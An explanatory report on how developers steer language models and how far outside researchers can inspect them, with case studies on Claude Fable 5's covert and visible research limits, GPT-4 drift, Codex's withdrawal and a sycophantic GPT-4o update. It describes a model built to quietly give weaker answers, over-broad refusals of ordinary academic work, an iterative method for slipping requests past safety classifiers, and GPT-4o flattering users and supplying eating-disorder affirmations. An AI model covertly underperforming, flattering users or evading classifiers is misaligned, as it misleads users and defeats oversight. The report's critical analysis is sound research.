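# Steered and open language models: what developer control lets researchers find out

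## What developers control and what researchers can reach

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The company that develops a model decides how it should behave, including what it helps with, what it refuses and what tone it takes. The company also decides how much of the model outsiders may examine, from only a chat window to the complete set of numbers that make up the model. Between 2023 and 2026, these decisions repeatedly determined what independent researchers could test, which harms they could document and whom they could hold accountable.

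Developer steering is anything a developer does to make a model behave in chosen ways, during training or while people use it. Access is what people outside the company can do with the model.

### Where a developer steers

Developers begin steering a model when they choose its training data. During training, the model processes text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not act as an assistant. Given the question "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well produce four more quiz questions. Knowledge that the developer leaves out of the training data is hard for anyone to add later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a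 2025 experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from the training data. The resulting model was over ten times more resistant to later attempts to train that knowledge into it than models with defences added afterwards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that filtering may also remove useful abilities.

In post-training, the developer then trains the base model on sample conversations and ratings of its answers until it follows instructions, refuses certain requests and keeps a recognisable character. This training changes the weights, so its effects are present in every copy of the model. People who have the weights can undo these effects with further training, and regularly do.

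The system prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. It is a set of instructions that the developer, or a business building a product on the model, places before the user's message, often hidden from the user. One employee can write a new system prompt, and it takes effect at once. Three times in 2025, a modified system prompt reached people using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on the social network X. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that two incidents were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

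Safety classifiers are separate models that check requests or answers. Some score the user's text, some score the reply, and others monitor the main model's internal activity or the reasoning it writes out before answering. When a score crosses the developer's threshold, the service can log the exchange, block it, or fall back to a less capable model. A fallback is harder to notice than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. Unless the service announces the switch, the answer only looks a little worse. Developers increasingly use classifiers in addition to post-training, although Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past the combined safeguards at a high rate.

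A steering vector changes a model's internal computation as it runs. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of numbers *h*, often several thousand long. The developer prepares a second list *v* of the same length and replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the change. One common way to obtain *v* is to run the model on two sets of texts that differ in a single respect, such as polite and rude replies, and subtract the average *h* of the rude replies from that of the polite ones. Adding *v* then makes the output more polite, and subtracting it makes the output ruder. If α is too large, the output becomes gibberish.

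Finally, the developer or host chooses which version of the model answers, and the name on a menu may not identify it. A host can update the weights, substitute a lighter model when traffic is heavy, or store the weights with fewer digits to save money. A hosted model can change without notice, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release*, whereas a copy on one's own hardware stays the same.

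Suppose a student asks a hosted chatbot why some influenza strains spread more easily between people than others. A service that uses every one of these methods might handle the request like this (companies differ in the order and in how many steps they use):

1. The service checks the student's account and picks the model version.
2. It puts the system prompt in front of the question. The model's input is now one long text, of which the student wrote the last line.
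3. An input classifier scores that text. Influenza and easier spread in one sentence could push the score over the threshold, in which case the service blocks the request or falls back to a weaker model.
4. If the request passes, the main model generates a reply token by token. The choice of training data and the post-training act here, through the weights. A steering vector, if the developer uses one, also enters here, at every token.
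5. An output classifier scores the reply as it appears and can cut it off.
6. The student reads what is left.

If the reply is short and vague, the training data may have lacked the relevant virology, or post-training may have made the model cautious about viruses. The system prompt may forbid the topic, or the student may have been talking to the fallback model. These cases look alike from the chat window, but they call for different complaints to different people. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes this a central objection to testing from outside, since an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study the filters separately from the model. Doing so requires deeper access to the system.

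### How far in a researcher can get

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) introduced the idea of ranking releases by degree. It places generative systems made public between 2018 and 2022 on six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. (An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's own program send requests to the model.) More open releases are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but they leave the developer with less power to control risks. Examples include GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 in four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms, and the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its hosted release began.

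*Beyond Release* revises the scheme by separating what a developer has made available from what people can use in practice, which depends on resources, technical usability and usefulness for a given purpose. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, is free to download, but Solaiman and colleagues calculate that running it takes at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. A university group without $200,000 to spend could download the weights but would have to rent computers to run the model, or work with a smaller one.

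For research on language models, the most useful steps differ slightly from the 2023 ones, because two kinds of API access matter a great deal. The first returns log probabilities. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the log probability is the natural logarithm of that probability (about −0.1 for a 90% chance and −0.7 for a 50% chance). The second is a fine-tuning API, which trains a closed model further on a customer's examples while the developer keeps the weights.

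| Level of access | What it adds | An experiment that the row above does not allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat window | Typing requests and reading replies | Try by hand to talk a released chatbot past its refusals |
| API | Sending requests from a program, with one's own instructions and settings | Put the same 100 algebra questions to the model every hour and plot its accuracy |
| API with log probabilities | The model's own odds for its likeliest next tokens | Detect a silent change in the model from a single token of output |
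| Fine-tuning API | Further training on chosen examples | Train the model on harmless examples and measure whether it refuses fewer dangerous requests afterwards |
| Downloadable weights | Reading and altering everything inside the model | Add a steering vector, or delete a known share of the weights, and measure the effect |
| Weights with training data and intermediate versions | The text behind the model and snapshots taken during training | Find when in training a behaviour appears and search the data for its likely source |

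The models in the first four rows are closed, meaning that people can use them only through the developer's service or a licensed host's. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate versions. Journalists and companies often call both kinds "open source". Bengio and colleagues use the term more strictly and exclude Meta's Llama models, which come with a restrictive licence and without the training code.

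The chat window and the plain API give researchers black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets them read and change the model's weights and internal activity. Access to log probabilities falls between the two, and Casper and colleagues class it as "grey-box".

A company can sell the deeper access in one row and withhold the shallower access in another. The *International AI Safety Report* lists GPT-5 as a model that customers can fine-tune, but a table in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) shows that GPT-5 returns no log probabilities.

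One question, whether a hosted model has changed since last week, shows what the middle rows are worth. With a plain API, the obvious method is to repeat a test. Chauvin and colleagues priced this for 100 algebra questions, asked every hour at the rates for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and got $332 a year. Their own method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back and records the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. These figures wobble from one request to the next even when nothing has changed, so the method collects a batch from each period, averages the log probability of each token and takes the mean absolute difference:

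S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Here n is the number of different tokens observed, and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the averages for token i in the two periods. To judge whether S is large, the test pools both batches, splits them at random many times and counts how often a random split gives an S at least as large as the real split does. Hourly monitoring costs 14 cents a year.

To test the method, the researchers needed models that had changed by a known amount, which no API supplies. They downloaded five small open-weight models and made 290 altered copies by fine-tuning some, deleting weights from others and adding random noise to the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the log-probability test scored 0.915 at telling altered copies from originals, and the algebra test scored 0.878. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gain in accuracy is modest. The log-probability test's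 advantages are its lower cost and its sensitivity to small changes. It detected changes in some models after a single step of fine-tuning, but a lighter form of fine-tuning, which barely changes the weights, was hard to detect with any method.

This kind of access is shrinking among the leading closed models. According to Hsiao, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google offered them in Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. Anthropic's Claude has never offered them. Hsiao gives no reason for the withdrawals, but one possible reason is that researchers have used log probabilities to work out details of a closed model's size and architecture that its developer had kept secret.

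### Two scales that move separately

Developers steer open models as well as closed ones, and closed models are not entirely out of researchers' reach. A person who downloads an open-weight model receives the results of the developer's data choices and post-training along with the weights. For its gpt-oss models, released with open weights in August 2025, OpenAI used techniques meant to withstand tampering and reported that deliberately harmful fine-tuning did not bring the models up to its high-capability thresholds. Whoever runs an open model controls the other points of steering, writing the system prompt, keeping or dropping the classifiers and deciding when to change version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls disabling content filters on open models trivial.

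Most people, however, use large open-weight models through a host, which then controls them. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted endpoints (a model as served by one company) for over four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They could not confirm the changes, because two hosts declined to give details, two companies did not reply, and the test cannot distinguish new weights from new server software. Even so, a researcher who cites results from an open-weight model on a rented service may be no better able to repeat them than one who used a closed model.

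In their 2026 law article *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma take the argument further and treat each component as having its own degree of openness. They list system prompts separately from weights, data and source code. A company could publish its system prompt and keep its weights secret, or do the reverse.

A developer can also give selected outsiders access to a closed model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic let the research organisation Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute test Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week before its release. The paper therefore grades outside testing on depth of access to the model, information about it, and time. A developer can give testers a safeguard-minimised model, a version with its refusals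 and filters reduced, so that they can measure what the model can do without those safeguards. Developers can also give fuller access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's machines but cannot copy the model.

### What each side wants

Developers have practical reasons to keep control. A developer that hosts its model can watch for misuse, limit how fast a customer sends requests, block an account and repair a fault for every user at once. Publishing the weights gives up these controls permanently, since nobody can recall the copies. Developers also have a financial reason, because leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and competitors could use the details. Admitting outsiders takes staff time and carries some risk of leaks, though Charnock and colleagues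 think companies can manage both with precautions familiar from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a single employee who handles the auditors.

Researchers want to find dangerous abilities that a company's own tests missed, trace a behaviour to its cause, and repeat an experiment on the same model a year later. They disagree about how much access this takes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because querying a system shows how that specific system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, and that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. These positions are compatible. A black-box test of a hosted service measures the model and its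 filters together, which is what the public uses, but it gives little idea of what the model would do if a filter failed.

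## Claude Fable 5 and its hidden limits on AI research

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners that defend important software, and Claude Fable 5 to the general public. The two share the same weights but differ in the classifiers around Fable 5, which check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model). When a classifier flagged a request, the service switched to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and notified the user.

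Fable 5 had another safeguard that took effect without notifying the user. Anthropic disclosed it in section 1.5 of its *System Card* (2026), the 319-page safety document released with the two models. Fable 5 would still answer requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable language models, but its answers would be deliberately less effective. The examples were building pretraining pipelines (the software that prepares and feeds text to a base model during training), building the infrastructure that spreads one training run over many machines, and designing the chips that do the computing. Anthropic has since rewritten the section, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original at length.

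Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average number of requests and accounted for all the affected traffic, the limits would affect about 30% of their requests. An AI laboratory probably sends far more requests than the average customer, so the true share was likely lower, but only Anthropic had the figures to calculate it.

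The launch announcement did not mention these hidden limits. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong the day after the release, the announcement listed the three visible categories and promised to tell users about every fallback. Readers who saw only the announcement would have concluded that Fable 5 had no hidden restrictions.

### Three ways to weaken an answer

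Anthropic named three methods: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It did not publish the altered prompts or the vectors, so the examples below only illustrate how each method could work.

Prompt modification means the service changes the text before the model reads it. It might add a hidden line where a system prompt goes, asking for a short and general answer. Prompt modification is the easiest of the three for a user to discover, because people can sometimes get a model to repeat its hidden instructions.

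A steering vector changes a model's internal activity without changing its prompt. To weaken engineering help, a developer could build one by contrasting careless and expert answers to the same programming questions, then add it at low strength. A user who asked to see the model's instructions would find nothing unusual in them.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on for the model and leaves the original weights as they were. In the commonest version, low-rank adaptation, each large table of weights *W* stays fixed and training adjusts only two thin tables, *B* and *A*. The model then computes with

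W′ = W + BA

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix *W* holds about 16.8 million numbers. An add-on made of a 4,096 × 8 matrix *B* and an 8 × 4,096 matrix *A* holds 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. A company could train such an add-on on mediocre answers, keep it in memory beside the main model, and switch it on only for flagged requests.

With all three methods, the user still gets a fluent reply from the model they chose. But weakening a model without breaking it is apparently difficult. Anthropic reports in the system card that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which it tracked as a possible sign of distress in the model. It says the launched version did not raise measured distress above the level in the unmodified model.

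### Why Anthropic limited this work, and why it hid the limits

Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction itself. It did not want to help other developers build systems as risky as its own more quickly when their safeguards might be weaker, although it said it was uncertain how severe that risk was. It also wanted to enforce its existing terms of service, which forbid customers to build competing models with Claude. A technical limit also restricts customers who would ignore that written rule. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* takes the passage to be mainly about rivals in China, but this is a guess, since Anthropic named no one.

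Neither reason requires secrecy. Anthropic explained the secrecy only when it gave it up, in a statement that *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can cover a narrower set of requests, and Anthropic could ship it quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that the classifier flags by mistake).

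An attacker can get past a classifier by sending many variations of a blocked request and recording which ones pass. They keep the variations closest to the forbidden request, vary those again, and continue until a harmful request gets through. The attacker learns something from each notice of a block. The LessWrong essay cites a method of this kind from the UK's AI Security Institute, boundary-point jailbreaking, which worked against Anthropic's own classifiers. A developer can respond by drawing the boundary wider than necessary, so that a slightly reworded harmful request still falls inside it. Anthropic calls this extra width a safety margin and says it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin also blocks more harmless requests.

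If every request gets an answer, this search becomes much slower, so the boundary can stay narrow. The attacker has to decide whether each answer is slightly worse than it should be, and for code that trains a large model, that could take a long and expensive run.

This argument is reasonable, but it applies at least as well to the subjects where Anthropic chose visible fallbacks. The essay asks why Fable 5 does not also pretend to look for software vulnerabilities and report finding none, since an attacker could hardly distinguish that from an honest failure. If secrecy protects a safeguard so well, biology and cybersecurity would seem to need it more than chip design does.

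Readers of the essay also disagreed about who could detect the hidden limits. One commenter argued that a state-backed laboratory would spend a few hours studying the pattern and then treat weakened answers as refusals, while ordinary users would lack the time and expertise to do so. Another replied that a laboratory that had never seen the model's full ability on this kind of work would have nothing to compare the answers with. Nobody tested either claim. The first commenter is probably right that the secrecy would hurt ordinary users more, because checking takes many repeated trials, and a large laboratory can run more of them than a doctoral student can.

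### What researchers objected to

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that protests began within hours of the release. They came from people who often disagree with each other. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy appalling and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it strengthened the claim that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

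Much of the anger was about errors that nobody could report. Companies that run classifiers learn about false positives largely from customer complaints, and a customer who never sees a flag doesn't know there is anything to complain about. The limits could therefore have affected the wrong people for months, or spread to new subjects, while users noticed at most that the model seemed a little worse. *Claude Fable5 is allowed to sabotage your app if you're a competitor*, a blog post by Ready that criticises the clause, describes the problem for an ordinary software company. Many such companies now fine-tune small language models or train models that sort search results, and the line between this work and frontier development is unclear. If Claude gives bad advice on one of these projects, the programmer cannot tell whether the model made a mistake, the problem has no solution, or a hidden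 restriction affected the answer.

Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% was meant to answer this worry. An outsider had no way to check it.

Some safety research closely resembles the work Anthropic wanted to slow down. For example, someone studying whether filtered training data makes a model safer has to build a pretraining pipeline. According to the LessWrong essay, almost none of the writer's friends who do safety research could say whether their projects would trigger the limits, and they became reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. They would have lost the model's help even if the classifier never affected their requests.

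The hidden limits could also have spoiled experiments. Suppose a university group asks Fable 5 to write the code for two ways of training a model, to find out which works better. If the classifier flags the first request and misses the second, the group compares weakened code with normal code and publishes the difference as a finding about training methods. Repeating the experiment would not reveal the mistake, since the classifier would probably flag the same request again.

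Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction whether hidden or visible. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while holding others back, so the most advanced company would move further ahead. The LessWrong essay makes the same point about academics and open-source developers. Anthropic would presumably reply that a lead for a careful company is safer than a close race. That depends on whether Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, which is difficult for outsiders to judge if they cannot use the best research tools.

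The essay's last objection concerns trust in the model itself. Researchers who study deceptive AI worry about a model that appears to help while quietly doing worse than it can. The hidden limits would have made Fable 5 behave this way by its developer's design. Anthropic evidently saw the connection, since its system card assesses the risk that Claude might covertly undermine research at other AI companies. The first version of that assessment included a footnote about the alignment of models under these safeguards.

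In Anthropic's favor, it published the policy, though in an obscure place. Several readers observed that the company could have weakened the answers without telling anyone.

### The reversal

On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic told Fortune and WIRED that it would make the limits visible, and it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". On 11 June it published a revised system card with a changelog that lists the replacement for the hidden method and the removal of the footnote.

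The new version kept the restriction but changed how it works. A classifier still flags frontier LLM development. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to the latest Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. Flagged API requests get a refusal labeled with a category, and developers can choose to have them sent automatically to a weaker model. Willison welcomed the notice but thought Anthropic should have dropped the category altogether.

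The change brought users more false positives. Anthropic warned Fortune to expect this while it refined the classifiers, and wrote in the revised system card that it had put coverage ahead of precision in order to launch sooner. One commenter on the LessWrong essay soon triggered the new fallback while checking and trying to correct the mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint. Opus 4.8 did the job well enough that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without the notice. This is a single anecdote, but it shows both a drawback and a benefit of the visible classifier, which flagged what sounds like ordinary academic work but let the user know.

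### What a score for Fable 5 measures

The visible fallbacks caused a different problem for independent testing organisations. They wanted to know how good Fable 5 was, but on many questions they got an answer from Opus 4.8 or no answer at all.

The clearest case is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult multiple-choice science questions. When Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, ran it on Fable 5 through the API, the model refused many questions on biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) says the company therefore let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused, and the combination scored 93.18%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, also gives the score when every refusal counts as a wrong answer, which is 55.56%. The combined score ranked second among the models Vals AI had tested, and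 the lower score ranked 94th. Anthropic's own score for Mythos 5 is a useful comparison because that model has the same weights without Fable 5's additional safeguards.

| What answered the questions | Score | What the score measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 94.1% | What the weights can do |
| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering what it refused | 93.18% | What a customer gets with the fallback switched on |
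| Fable 5 alone, with refusals counted as wrong | 55.56% | What a customer gets from Fable 5 itself, across all questions |

Fable 5's low score comes mostly from refusals, so it is not evidence that the model is bad at science. The difference between the two Fable 5 scores, 37.62 percentage points, is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right. Another 6.82% of the answers were wrong, and the published figures do not show which model gave them. If Fable 5 gave them all, it attempted 62.38% of the questions and got 89% of those right. If Opus 4.8 gave them all, Fable 5 attempted 55.56% and made no mistakes. Fable 5 therefore refused between 38% and 44% of the questions and got between 89% and 100% of the rest right.

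Even that range is weak evidence of how the model would have done on the questions it refused. Those were probably concentrated in biology and chemistry, and a model can be better at physics than at chemistry. Only someone with access to Mythos 5 can run the whole test on the same weights, so outside testers cannot check Anthropic's 94.1%.

On the Vals Index, which covers a broader set of tasks, Fable 5's score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, recorded fallbacks in about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, while Anthropic said they occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Both figures may well be right, since benchmarks contain more graduate-level science questions than typical customer sessions do.

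Long tasks are harder to separate because the switch can happen partway through. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests models on long assignments they complete by themselves, the testers reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. On the tasks Fable 5 did entirely by itself, it passed 22.8%, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On the tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The article gives a combined rate of 22.0%, but a 35% share would make it 21.0%, so the testers must have weighted or grouped the tasks differently. Comparing models only on the tasks without a switch may also favor some models, because the classifiers determined which tasks those were.

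Anthropic could make a cleaner comparison because it has both versions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests programming work at a computer's command line, it ran 89 tasks five times each. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Safety refusals sent only 20.9% of Fable 5's trials to Opus 4.8, but most of the new weights' advantage over the older model disappeared on this test.

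Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days so that its classifiers could work. The ARC Prize Foundation, a well-known tester, would not hand over its secret test questions on those terms, so it did not run its verified tests on the model. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* adds that Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years, and that Microsoft restricted the model internally because of the retention rule.

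Testers could calculate the 55.56% figure because the API reported each refusal. Under the hidden limits on frontier LLM development, they would have received a full set of answers labeled as Fable 5's, and could not have calculated either the refusal rate or the model's accuracy without the limits.

### Suspension and return

Access to both models stopped on 12 June, three days after their release. Anthropic suspended them because of a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a documentation page that keeps a copy of the system card. Export controls restrict which countries and people may receive a technology, but the suspension seems to have applied to American users too, because The Batch, which has a US publisher, described the models as withdrawn and looked forward to their return.

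Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* discusses a bypass of the company's safeguards that Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive security work. It still worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic also describes testing by researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce.

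Fable 5 returned under the same name but with different filters, so scores from its first three days describe a service that no longer exists. Later in the summer, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it was loosening the limits for everyday health questions, clinical work and teaching, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to the fallback model. By then the fallback model had changed from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5. A tester who repeated the GPQA run after these changes could get a different score even though Fable 5's weights were the same.

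### The limits on AI research since June

The restriction on frontier LLM development remains and now extends beyond the Fable models. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists classifiers for frontier LLM development among those that can interrupt a conversation. The page also covers Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. The help page for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 lists the same classifiers. Anthropic's developer documentation includes "frontier_llm" as a refusal category alongside "cyber" and "bio".

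These notices are better for researchers than no notice, but they are easy to overlook. The introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted subjects, and the card has no section corresponding to the old section 1.5. Someone who wants to know whether Claude restricts AI research now has to look in the help pages.

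The help pages also suggest how Anthropic has tried to make probing harder without hiding the limits. It charges for refusals in biology, distillation and frontier LLM development even when the model has produced no output, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does not charge for such refusals in cybersecurity. An attacker who sends thousands of variations to find where the limits are pays for each one, but a researcher whose harmless request sets off the classifier also pays. As of September 2026, Anthropic says that false positives are rarest in the categories where it charges, but those pages give no false positive rates that would let a customer check this.

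Fallbacks still distort the scores of the newer models. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that weaker models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks on the SRE Bench test. Fable 5.1 scored 22.90% with their help and 10.69% when those tasks counted as failures, so it solved 28 tasks by itself and 32 with a fallback.

Vals AI also ran Fable 5.1 on its RSI Index, five tasks in which a model does research and development on language models by itself. This is close to the work that Anthropic set out to limit, yet Fable 5.1 came first with 35.03%, ahead of Opus 5 with 32.10%. The result is weak evidence for Anthropic's claim that the classifiers don't affect most AI research, because Vals AI doesn't report the number of fallbacks on this test, and five tasks are too few to show which research the classifiers limit.

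## ChatGPT and other hosted models that change or disappear

Anthropic's classifiers determined which of its models answered a question. A developer can also update the model offered under a given name, or withdraw it permanently. Published results about the old model then become hard to check, because nobody outside the company can rerun the experiments.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was getting worse. OpenAI denied degrading it. The company's API offered March and June versions of both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, so Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, could ask both versions of each model the same questions.

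One test asked whether a number is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. The researchers used 500 primes and 500 non-primes and told the models to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version no longer wrote out its working despite the instruction, and usually answered just "No".

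Always answering "No" would score 50% on this test. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite (the paper's total of 99.7% is an addition error), so it recognised only about 12 of the 500 primes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, had objected to the paper's first version, which tested only primes. Their argument, in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, distinguishes what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires its abilities in the first and most expensive stage of training. Companies don't repeat that stage, but they regularly redo post-training, which can bring out or suppress an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the models 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite".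 In their view, all four versions were guessing, and the update had changed the guess.

Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers of their own and still found a drop of 33 percentage points. Both results can be right because the tests used different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every composite with a factor below 30, so that no model could find the answer by a shortcut. Chen and colleagues drew at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of those are even, and about 95% have a factor below 30. The March version could handle such cases. Given 16,450, for example, it identified the number as even and answered correctly. It probably had a modest ability to spot easy factors, which the June version no longer showed when given the same prompt.

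The same thing happened on a harder counting task, where GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% and its answers shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the study doesn't establish a lost ability, because nobody showed that the June version would have failed if it had written out its working. The study does show that a finding about prompts can stop holding within three months. In March, asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy on the prime test from 59.6% to 84.0%, but in June the same request raised it only from 51.0% to 51.1%.

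A comparison like this also needs a baseline, because a model can give different answers to the same question on the same day. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a single version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. GPT-4 changed its answer on 67.6% of the counting questions, far more than either rate. Smaller changes are harder to interpret, and the 2026 paper criticises this whole line of research for never stating how small a change its tests could detect.

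Chen and colleagues published their prompts and all the models' answers, so Narayanan and Kapoor could read the steps the March version wrote out themselves. Those files are now the main evidence left. The GPT-3.5 versions from the study are no longer available, and Killed by OpenAI, a hobby site that tracks the company's discontinued products, lists the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as shut down too.

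### The withdrawal of Codex

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Codex, its family of models for writing code, three days later. Researchers had been using one of them, code-davinci-002, for free. The AI Snake Oil newsletter's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counts 96 papers with "Codex" in their abstracts, and calls this a likely undercount because it covers only one online archive.

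OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo as a replacement. People disagreed about whether it was better at programming, but that hardly matters for checking old results. If a result doesn't replicate on a different model, nobody can tell whether the models differ or the original paper was wrong.

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* quotes OpenAI spokesperson Logan Kilpatrick, who defended the shutdown by saying that Codex had been free and "in a limited beta" from the start. That is a fair point, since giving away a test product does not commit a company to running it forever. However, researchers who wanted to study Codex had no other way to access it.

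After the protests, OpenAI said that researchers could apply for continued access, though only "for a limited period of time", and didn't say who would qualify. The model kept running for at least ten more weeks, since OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute failure on 2 June. During that time, at least, the company decided who could check the published work.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

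In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because of the harm it might do. The company had started releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

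OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI's short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to post-training, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

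A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks whether a weak business plan is good, and training combines two scores into one reward:

R = w₁ × (main signal) + w₂ × (user approval)

An honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.3 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the honest answer. If the two count equally, the honest answer averages 0.6 and the flattering one 0.7, so training favours flattery even though the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

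Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company decided to go ahead. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which training had just begun to reward. A flattering model could therefore do well in both training and the trial.

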